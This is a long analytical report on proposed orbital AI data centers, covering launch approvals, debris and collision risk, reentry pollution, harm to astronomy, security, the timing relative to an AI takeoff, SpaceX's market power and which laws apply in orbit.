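The rockets launch from spaceports surrounded by neighbors, wildlife and airline routes, and SpaceX needs a new review each time it wants to substantially raise the number of launches allowed. A program launching 100 GW a year at 20 kg/kW would need 92 times as many flights as the present limits allow. Moving data centers to orbit therefore replaces many local approvals with a few federal ones. This is usually faster, but a court order or a less friendly administration could hold up the entire program, whereas a vote in one Ohio town stops only one data center.

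Forethought thinks it more likely than not that flight limits won't block a buildout, because two 2025 executive orders direct agencies to speed up launch approvals. That seems right for the first few gigawatts a year. Forethought also expects a hundredfold increase in launches could provoke new political opposition, much as data centers have.

### Crowding in the dawn-dusk band

SpaceX's reply to objectors includes a sample layout in which about half of the satellites would fly in sun-synchronous orbits, in two narrow bands at 707–744 km and 967–1,002 km. The other half would fly in orbits tilted about 30° from the equator and spend roughly a third of their time in Earth's shadow. If all million satellites had the same design, they would therefore average about 100 GW, not 120 GW.

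The lower sun-synchronous band would hold 244,882 satellites in 22 rings stacked less than 2 km apart, with a satellite about every 4 km along each ring. They would travel in nearly the same direction, so they would pass one another slowly. The greater danger comes from debris and dead satellites that cross the band at around 10 km/s.

Amazon, which is building its own constellation, warned of a "wall of satellites" that would obstruct other companies' launches. SpaceX replied that its system would occupy only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 km altitude, and that it has launched over 10,000 satellites without seriously restricting launch windows. The percentage follows from drawing a tube 1 km wide around each orbit. The arithmetic is right, but the percentage doesn't show how often an object crossing this space would hit something.

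A rough estimate is possible from the layout. Seen from the side, the lower band is a sheet about 45,000 km long and 37 km high, with one satellite for every 6.7 km². AI1's original design has about 600 m² of solar panels, which would lie flat in that sheet to face the Sun. A fragment in a circular orbit at that height would cross the sheet about 10,600 times a year, so it would make

10,600 × 600 m² ÷ 6,700,000 m² ≈ 0.95 hits a year.

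Each fragment too small to track, and therefore to avoid, would hit about one satellite a year while it stayed in the band. Marcy counts more than a million objects of 1 to 10 cm in low Earth orbit, but only a small share are at the right height. Many hits would only punch a hole in a solar panel. The International Space Station has survived more than 1,400 recorded impacts, mostly with minor damage. But a 1 kg object moving at 10 km/s has as much energy as 12 kg of TNT, enough to shatter a satellite.

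If each collision produces enough fragments to cause more than one further collision, the number of fragments grows even without new launches. This cascade, called Kessler syndrome, could make a band of orbits unusable for decades. How close Starmind would come to that point depends on how its satellites break up and how quickly the fragments fall. In March, SpaceX told the FCC that it would do detailed collision analyses once it had settled the satellite's design and altitudes.

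Starlink's safety record is the best argument in SpaceX's favor. The company reports only one inactive satellite in orbit after more than 20,000 satellite-years of operation. Forethought found no confirmed failure from debris in about 27,000 satellite-years. SpaceX automated collision avoidance during that period, and each satellite now makes 35 to 40 avoidance maneuvers a year. At that rate, a million satellites would make more than one maneuver every second. Software can handle that many, but other operators would need constantly updated positions for the whole fleet. SpaceX already publishes its satellites' predicted paths about once an hour.

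But the record comes from lower orbits. At about 550 km, the thin air pulls a dead satellite down within a few years, which helps keep the number of inactive ones small. At 1,000 km, falling can take decades or longer. If 1% of a million satellites there failed and couldn't be controlled, 10,000 large objects would drift through the fleet. A larger fleet can add more fragments and dead satellites, which raise the risk to each satellite. Forethought's argument that this risk doesn't grow with the size of the fleet holds only for debris already in orbit.

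Crowding should not prevent the first gigawatts. A one-gigawatt fleet of AI1 satellites would be smaller than Starlink, and SpaceX could put it at 500 to 600 km, where there is also less radiation. The risk of collision grows with hundreds of thousands of satellites in higher orbits, especially if other companies launch there too. Starcloud has applied for 88,000 satellites and Blue Origin for 51,600. Van Berkel notes that in Google's tight clusters, debris from one damaged satellite could also hit neighbors only a few hundred meters away.

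### What burning satellites leave in the air

A satellite that burns up on reentry turns much of its aluminum into tiny particles of aluminum oxide. Van Berkel describes a simulation by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration in which 10,000 tonnes of material reenter each year. The particles gathered at heights of 10 to 30 km, poleward of 30° north and south. They changed temperatures in the mesosphere, the layer above about 50 km, by up to 1.5°C, and weakened the ozone hole in spring. The simulation suggests this much material is enough to alter the upper atmosphere, although a weaker ozone hole is not in itself harmful.

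Orbital data centers would soon exceed that amount. If all the satellites burn up after five years, the mass coming down each year eventually equals the mass going up. Launching 1 GW a year would then bring down one to four times the simulated mass each year, depending on the mass per kilowatt. Maintaining a 100 GW fleet would bring down 20 to 80 times the simulated mass each year, and launching 100 GW a year 100 to 400 times. The effect may not grow in proportion to the mass, and a computing satellite may contain less aluminum than the simulation assumes, but present evidence does not support calling pollution on that scale harmless.

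SpaceX told the FCC that two European Space Agency studies had found the effect of reentries negligible compared with other human activities. The FCC relied on those studies when it approved thousands of Starlink satellites in 2022, and a federal appeals court upheld its decision. But those satellites were far fewer and lighter than a million AI1s. SpaceX promises to start with a much smaller number, measure the effects and adjust its plans. That approach is sensible, but satellites reenter about five years after launch, so SpaceX would have several larger batches in orbit by the time the first large batch burned up.

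Moving retired satellites to graveyard orbits would keep the particles out of the atmosphere but leave the satellites in space as possible debris. A million-satellite fleet would add about 200,000 of them a year.

It is also unclear which agency would assess the total effect. The FCC ruled that environmental and astronomical effects are outside its jurisdiction, and the FAA's reviews cover launches and landings. SpaceX argues that the main US environmental review law doesn't apply to operations in space. *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (Grossman, 2026) reports that the environmental law group Earthjustice accused the FCC of failing to consider the environmental impact.

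### Soot and carbon from launches

Rocket engines put soot directly into the stratosphere, where it absorbs sunlight and lasts much longer than soot near the ground. Starship's methane makes less soot than the kerosene in Falcon 9. SpaceX cites a 2022 federal report that found launches reduce total ozone by much less than 0.1%, but that finding reflects the launch rate at the time, fewer than 200 a year worldwide. Forethought considers soot negligible today but possibly significant at the thousands of Starship flights needed for 100 GW.

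Carbon dioxide is a smaller concern. Each flight burns about 1,000 tonnes of methane and emits about 2,750 tonnes of CO₂, so the 133 flights for a gigawatt at 20 kg/kW would emit roughly 370,000 tonnes. A gas plant running the same computers would emit about ten times as much each year. Counting manufacturing and replacements, Forethought finds that orbit emits 20 to 45 times less than a data center powered by a gas-heavy grid, but only two to five times less than one using solar power with some gas backup. A site on Earth with fully renewable power would be cleaner than orbit, so SpaceX's claim that orbital data centers are the most sustainable option is true only if the alternative burns gas.

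### Harm to astronomy

The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the FCC's decision. SpaceX aims to keep its satellites fainter than magnitude 7, the limit astronomers recommend. Fainter objects have higher magnitudes, and a difference of five magnitudes means a hundredfold difference in brightness. Under a dark sky, people can see objects as faint as about magnitude 6.

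Starlink V2 mini satellites, with about 105 m² of solar panels, appear at magnitude 6 to 7.5, according to Marcy. An AI1 with 600 m² would reflect nearly six times as much light if SpaceX treated it the same way. At its greater distance of about 725 km, it would appear at roughly magnitude 4.7 to 6.2, visible to the naked eye. To reach the target of magnitude 7, SpaceX would have to cut the reflected light by a further factor of two to eight. It is testing shades and tilting the panels away from Earth, but tilting them away from the Sun reduces the power they generate. The target is voluntary, since the FCC sets no limits on brightness.

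Dawn-dusk satellites are also a problem for astronomers because they stay in sunlight while the ground below is dark. At 1,000 km they would remain above the horizon for about two hours after sunset and two hours before sunrise at middle latitudes, and longer nearer the poles. A single structure kilometers across would be much worse. Marcy estimates that a 5 GW array 4 km wide would look almost as large as the Moon and brighter than Venus.

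Dimming the satellites in visible light would not solve the problem at other wavelengths. Each AI1 would radiate over 100 kW of heat, which van Berkel calls a major headache for infrared astronomy. No accepted limit exists for such emissions, but SpaceX says it is working with the National Science Foundation to develop one. Radio astronomers have also detected stray signals from Starlink's electronics at 115 to 175 MHz. These signals don't come from the transmitters, so SpaceX's promise to use its transmitters only for backup doesn't address them.

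### Theft, jamming and destruction

A model's weights, or parameters, are small enough to steal and extremely valuable. Forethought cites a security framework from the research institute RAND in which insiders and physical access are among the hardest threats to stop. A satellite has no staff or maintenance visits, and its builder can leave out docking ports and removable storage. The company could launch the satellite without the weights, send them up by encrypted link and design the system never to send them back down.

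The remaining weak points are on the ground. An attacker could tamper with chips before launch or break into mission control. In 2022 hackers disabled thousands of Viasat modems across Europe through a single flaw in the network's ground systems. A thief could also steal a model from the ordinary data center where it was trained, and companies seem likely to keep training models on Earth for years. The security benefit of orbit will stay limited until companies can train models there as well as run them.

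A satellite is easier to jam than a building connected by fiber. Starmind's laser links between satellites are hard to jam, but its traffic would reach users through Starlink, which uses radio. Russia jammed Starlink in Ukraine in 2022, and SpaceX largely overcame the jamming with software updates. In 2026, jamming by Iran caused the loss of more than 80% of data packets. SpaceX reduced the loss to about 10% in some areas but did not fully restore service. Such attacks cut off users in a region but do not damage the satellites' computers.

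Satellites also can't be hidden or buried. According to Forethought, a missile that can destroy one costs tens of millions of dollars, several times what an AI1 would probably cost. Shooting down a gigawatt's worth of satellites one at a time would take more than $80 billion of missiles, about twice the cost of the fleet. An attacker with few satellites of its own might scatter debris instead. By the estimate above, 10,000 untracked fragments that stayed in the lower sun-synchronous band would hit around 9,500 satellites in the first year, or 4% of those in the band, not counting any cascade.

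Other weapons leave less debris. US military intelligence believes that China is developing high-powered microwave weapons that could disable a satellite's electronics. Disabling thousands of satellites this way would require many weapons or a long campaign, and the operator could launch replacements in batches. A nuclear explosion in orbit could damage far more satellites at once, partly by filling a band of orbits with radiation that would wear out their chips. It would harm every country's satellites, so the most likely attacker would be a state with few of its own.

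## Whether orbital computing could arrive in time for an AI takeoff

Orbital data centers could relieve a power shortage during an AI takeoff only if four things are true:

1. Electricity, more than anything else, limits how much AI computing companies can run.
2. Chipmakers can supply enough chips to fill the satellites.
3. Rockets and satellite factories can add computing sooner than builders on the ground can.
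4. The computing that matters most in a takeoff can run in orbit.

Companies would pay a great deal for speed in a takeoff, so price matters less here than timing.

### Power or chips

Power was the most common limit on new AI computing in 2024 and 2025, but chips became the tighter one in 2026, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS. C. C. Wei, who runs TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, also blames the supply of wafers (the silicon discs chips are made on), not power. Yu's *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers* (2026) argues the opposite, as does Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026), which blames the difficulty of getting electricity to the sites.

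Both sides may be right about different companies. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI's executives said in early 2026 that their limit had moved from power to chips. The two shortages also reinforce each other. A company that expects to lack power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to build factories.

Prices give some idea of whether chips or power are in shorter supply. Renting an H100, a chip from 2023, costs more now than it did several years ago. That shows computing is scarce, but a shortage of either chips or powered buildings could push rents up. The market for components is better evidence. Some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025, and CNAS cites reports that TSMC turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. Chip companies would be unlikely to compete this hard for parts if finished chips were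 piling up for lack of electricity.

Delays in getting power are still expensive. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a year late costs a 100 MW US data center more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its total value. That is about $5 billion per gigawatt, close to what Nishball and colleagues' figures imply. But a delay in power costs this much only if the chips are ready, because the data center can't earn anything without them.

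Power may well become the main limit again once chip supply meets demand, which Wei doesn't expect until 2027. SpaceX hopes to start regular deployment of its AI satellites in 2028, so a power shortage could return at about the same time.

### Orbit needs the same chips

A gigawatt of AI1 satellites would need about 600,000 chips from the factories that also supply data centers on the ground, and those factories are full. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI will take just under 60% of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometer process, which makes most of the newest AI chips, in 2026 and 86% in 2027. For about two years, TSMC won't have enough cleanroom space to meet demand.

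AI companies have so far obtained more chips partly by outbidding phone makers. Chiam and colleagues calculate that taking a quarter of the 3-nanometer wafers meant for phones in 2026 would yield about 0.7 million more of Nvidia's Rubin chips. At AI1's 1.7 kW per chip, that is enough for about 1.2 GW of satellites. By 2027, phone makers will have few such wafers left to give up. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, and customers have already booked TSMC's next process, at 2 nanometers, through 2028. Musk wants to build his own chip factories, but those would also take years.

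Memory may stay scarce for longer. High-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, and the head of SK Hynix, one of its three main makers, has said the shortage could last until 2030. In November 2026 Nvidia was asking TSMC to start making memory as well, according to a report quoted in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). But the industry has a history of building too much after each shortage, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the risk that it will do so again. If that happened around 2030, chips would become plentiful and power would matter much more.

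When chips are scarce, a company should put each one where it will do the most work. A satellite loses some chips that a technician could have put back into service. At worst, it loses the full 20% average calculated earlier, or one year's work out of five. A chip that waits a year for power on the ground loses about as much. If a satellite could be running more than a year before a ground site, it would make better use of the chip. In a takeoff, a shorter head start could be enough, because early computing would be worth more and a satellite's losses build up gradually.

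### How fast builders on the ground can go

xAI finished its first Memphis data center, Colossus, in 122 days, and brought in hundreds of megawatts of gas generators so that it didn't have to wait for the grid. Few builders can match that. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to two years as more typical. Colossus needed about 300 MW, and larger sites take longer. The Abilene campus was due to take about two years to reach 1.2 GW, and Meta's Hyperion, at over 1.5 GW, will take four to five.

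On-site gas has also been less common than the attention it gets suggests. SemiAnalysis found that every major AI cluster except Musk's still ran on grid power. But data centers on Earth have kept adding capacity. OpenAI tripled its data center power in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

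Builders who can't get a grid connection can combine solar panels with batteries. To supply one gigawatt around the clock, Forethought assumes 3.5 GW of panels, 12 GWh of batteries, and gas turbines that run about a tenth of the time. Without gas, the site needs 4.6 GW of panels and 80 GWh of batteries. Forethought thinks the option without gas may be the fastest way to add a lot of power, because it avoids the long waiting lists for turbines.

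Adding 10 GW a year on Earth without gas would take 800 GWh of batteries, far more than all the grid batteries installed worldwide in 2025. But battery makers would only have to expand an industry that already works. Adding 10 GW a year in orbit would take 1,333 Starship flights annually at 20 kg/kW, and no Starship upper stage has yet flown twice.

### By 2028, by 2031 and by 2035

The next table compares how much capacity could be added in orbit and on the ground from the start of 2027. The orbital estimate assumes that Starship flights triple every year, from five in 2026 to 1,215 in 2031, and then grow by half each year. It also assumes that from 2028 on, half of the flights each carry 150 tonnes of AI satellites, which weigh 20 kg per kW and last five years.

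The low ground figures extend the IEA's forecast of average power use by all data centers, while the high ones cover only AI data centers. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts AI data centers at about 30 GW at the end of 2025. The high figures assume steady growth from there to 100 GW in 2030, continuing at the same rate afterward.

| Added since the start of 2027 | Orbit, with flights tripling | Forethought's slow and fast scenarios | Ground |
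|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 0.2 GW | 0 and about 37 GW | 21–24 GW |
| By the end of 2031 | 7 GW | 4 and at least 100 GW | 53–89 GW |
| By the end of 2035 | 60 GW | No figures | 95–295 GW |

Orbit would supply less than 1% of the new capacity by the end of 2028, 7 to 11% by 2031, and perhaps 17 to 39% by 2035. The 2035 figures are extrapolations and could easily be wrong by a factor of several. The assumed flight rates are also optimistic. Falcon's flight rate took five years to grow as much as Starship's would in less than two, and from 2030 SpaceX would need far more flights than its current approvals allow. Payloads of 100 tonnes would cut the orbital figures by a third, and satellites of 40 kg/kW would halve them.

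Orbital computing matches computing on the ground this decade only in Forethought's fast scenario. That scenario needs more than 10,000 flights in 2028, which launch pad capacity alone seems to rule out. Orbital data centers would therefore contribute almost nothing to a takeoff that began in 2027 and lasted two years, but a large orbital industry might already be running if the takeoff began in 2033.

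### What forecasters expect

Musk's forecast is the earliest. In the post announcing SpaceX's February 2026 purchase of xAI, quoted by van Berkel, Musk estimated that space would be the cheapest place to produce AI computing within two to three years, or by early 2029 at the latest. In July he promised large-scale deployment by 2028, according to *Data centers in space* (Giella, 2026).

Forethought thinks that, without transformative AI, orbital data centers are unlikely to hold a meaningful share of computing before 2030 but could receive much or even most new capacity during the 2030s. Karen Howard of the US Government Accountability Office told Giella that satellites able to replace large ground data centers would come in the mid-2030s. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said orbital data centers were "highly unlikely" to be practical or economical in the next decade or two,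 mainly because launches are rare and expensive.

These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different events. Orbital computing could become cheap for SpaceX in 2029 and still be a small share of all computing in 2032, since the fleet would have to grow from almost nothing. Musk and Garman also have products to sell, while Forethought and Howard have no obvious commercial stake. Forethought and Howard both expect orbital computing to become large in the 2030s, which fits the flight rates.

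*Data centers in space* also covers a November report by the Innovation for Cool Earth Forum (ICEF), an international climate conference. ICEF expects the technology within a few years, and calculates that maintaining a fleet to meet 10% of AI demand in 2030 would take at least 700 flights a year by rockets of Starship's size. If total AI demand is 100 GW and satellites last five years, SpaceX would have to replace 2 GW of the 10 GW fleet each year. At 100 tonnes per flight, 700 flights would carry about 35 kg per kW replaced, which is close to the heavier mass cases used here.

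### The work a takeoff would need

Much of the computing in a takeoff would probably be inference for AI agents that write code, design experiments and study the results. Single satellites are well suited to inference, as well as to reinforcement learning rollouts and small training runs. Van Berkel's study raises doubts about training the largest models in orbit but describes inference there as promising.

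Orbital data centers could therefore help even if they never trained a large model. They could answer chatbot requests and run agents, which would free power on the ground for training. AI data centers already use tens of gigawatts, and one large training run needs only a fraction of that, so there would be plenty of suitable work for the first several gigawatts in orbit.

A medium-sized experiment, such as a test of a new training method, may need thousands of linked chips for a few days, more than one AI1 satellite holds. If experiments of this size were holding up progress, satellites could help only by taking over other work, which would free chips on Earth for the experiments.

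### If AI speeds up engineering and industry

Forethought's forecast assumes no transformative AI, so it doesn't cover a takeoff. How a takeoff would change the forecast depends on whether AI speeds up only software or also physical industry.

In a software-driven explosion, AI systems improve the programs and training methods behind the next AI systems, using existing chips and without needing new power plants or rocket launches. If this happened within months, only satellites that SpaceX had already launched would matter. Gains in efficiency are already large. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year and computing capacity 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. However, AI researchers also need computing for experiments, and if a shortage slowed them, new chips and power would matter again.

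In an industrial explosion, AI systems and robots build factories, power plants and more robots, which then build still more. This would speed up construction on the ground too, and the ground starts far ahead. Suppose that when it begins, the ground is adding 20 GW a year and orbit 1 GW. If both rates double every year, orbit never catches up. If orbit's doubles every six months and the ground's every year, orbit gains one doubling a year on the ground and draws level after

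log₂ 20 ÷ (2 − 1) = 4.3 years.

A takeoff of two or three years would be over by then.

AI would shorten some steps much more than others. The table shows where the remaining time would go.

| | Faster with AI | Still slow |
|---|---|---|
| Starship | Heat-shield design, simulation, analysis of flight data | Flying the same ship repeatedly |
| Satellites | Radiator design, control software | Building and equipping factories |
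| Launch sites | Plans and license applications | Construction, noise and airspace limits |
| Chips | Chip design | Chip factories, at two to four years each |
| Ground power | Grid studies, permit applications | Turbines, transformers, construction, local consent |

If a four-year program were split evenly between design and analysis and physical work, and AI did the design and analysis ten times as fast, the program would still take 2 ÷ 10 + 2 = 2.2 years. Better simulation could also reduce the number of flight tests, but engineers would first have to check the simulations against real reentries. To show that a ship can fly 25 times, SpaceX has to fly one 25 times, which takes about five months at six days between flights. Satellites that had to last just two years could carry smaller solar arrays, but this would make a 20 kg/kW design only about a tenth lighter.

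Determined builders can also speed up physical work. Forethought notes that Tesla finished its Shanghai factory in 168 working days (about eight months), roughly a third of the usual time for a car plant. SpaceX might build satellite factories that quickly, but a company able to do that could also build solar farms quickly on Earth.

Building on the ground has another advantage in an emergency, because many of the delays are administrative. A government that considered AI computing urgent could waive permits, reorder the grid queue or set aside zones for data centers, but it couldn't waive engineering problems in orbital computing such as the heat of reentry. AI companies could also outbid other users for existing power. US power plants generate nearly 500 GW on average, so 5% of their output would supply about 25 GW, more than is likely to be added on the ground in the next two years. The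 Carnegie Endowment calculates that companies should be willing to pay at least double US power prices to open one year sooner.

A takeoff that put many people out of work might instead turn more towns against data centers, and an elected government might not want to overrule them. Orbital data centers would be most useful if that happened during a takeoff that lasted five years or more, and if Starship were already flying hundreds of times a year.

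### Growth to a terawatt

Orbit's advantages increase if demand keeps growing. Marcy cites projections that US data centers will need more than 100 GW by 2035 and that AI worldwide could eventually need close to a terawatt (1,000 GW). Forethought estimates that 100 GW of solar-powered data centers would take up 5,000 to 10,000 km² of land. At that rate, a terawatt would take up 50,000 to 100,000 km², an area between the sizes of Costa Rica and South Korea.

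The world's deserts have room for that many times over, so local opposition would limit construction long before a lack of land did. A reader commenting on Forethought's study pointed out that in many parts of the world few local people would object, or regulators would care more about a developer's money than about the objections. An American company that had to build at home, for security or because of export rules, would run into opposition much sooner than one that could build anywhere.

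Forethought argues that growth tightens limits on the ground while easing those in orbit, and that space could eventually hold about a billion times as much computing as Earth. The Sun's total output is roughly a billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth, so the figure describes collectors all around the Sun and doesn't apply to satellites at 700 km. In low Earth orbit, a terawatt would take 8.3 million AI1 satellites, more than eight times the one million in SpaceX's application to the FCC. At 20 kg/kW, replacing them every five years would take about 27,000 flights a year, with 4 million tonnes of old satellites burning up in the atmosphere annually. Larger factories would make satellites cheaper, but crowding and pollution would get worse.

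A terawatt is also far beyond most forecasts for the next few years. Van Berkel cites a McKinsey projection that the world will add well under 100 GW of AI data centers in 2030, less than Musk wants to launch in a single year. The long-term case for orbit is therefore strongest for people who already expect AI to transform the economy.

### One owner for the rocket and the lab

SpaceX has the only rocket likely to make orbital computing cheap in the next few years, and it now owns xAI, which develops leading AI models. If most new computing went to orbit, xAI's rivals would need a competitor's permission to grow. Forethought thinks SpaceX has good reason to enter the market even at a loss, because it could use its years as the only cheap heavy launcher to build a lead that lasts after other launch companies catch up. In a takeoff, SpaceX might be able to hold rivals back without refusing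 to launch their satellites, just by launching its own six months earlier.

If orbit supplies about a tenth of new capacity through 2031, SpaceX would have an advantage but not control. It would still depend on Nvidia and TSMC for chips, and on the US government for launch licenses. The danger would grow in the 2030s if orbit's share of new capacity grew. Regulators could require SpaceX to sell launches to rivals on equal terms, much as they have required railways and telephone companies to serve all customers. ICEF proposes an international space traffic authority whose duties would include preventing monopoly control, and wants large deployments to wait until such safeguards exist. Either measure would be easier to adopt before SpaceX has an orbital computing business to defend.

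### Whose rules apply

Forethought warns that AI developers could exploit uncertainty about which country's rules apply in orbit, though the basic rules are fairly clear. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it, and every country must authorize and supervise what its companies do in space. If the United States registers the Starmind satellites, they will be under US law wherever they fly.

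The reach of other laws is less clear. Many privacy laws apply to a company because of its customers, and these would still apply if its computers were in orbit. But a state law that covers data centers within the state's borders might not. A company could try to register its satellites in a country with looser rules, as many shipowners do with their ships. It would still need permission from the country it launched from, and export approval for restricted US chips.

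Enforcement is a harder problem than jurisdiction. Anyone with a good telescope can count the satellites and roughly estimate their power from the size of their panels, but can't tell which AI model they are running. On the ground, inspectors can enter a building, and a government can cut off its electricity. A satellite makes its own power, so the authorities would have to rely on the operator to shut it down, or jam or destroy it. Neither the FCC nor the FAA decides what the AI on board may do. A government that wanted independent monitoring, or its own way to switch the computers off, would have to require the equipment before launch, because nobody could install it afterward.
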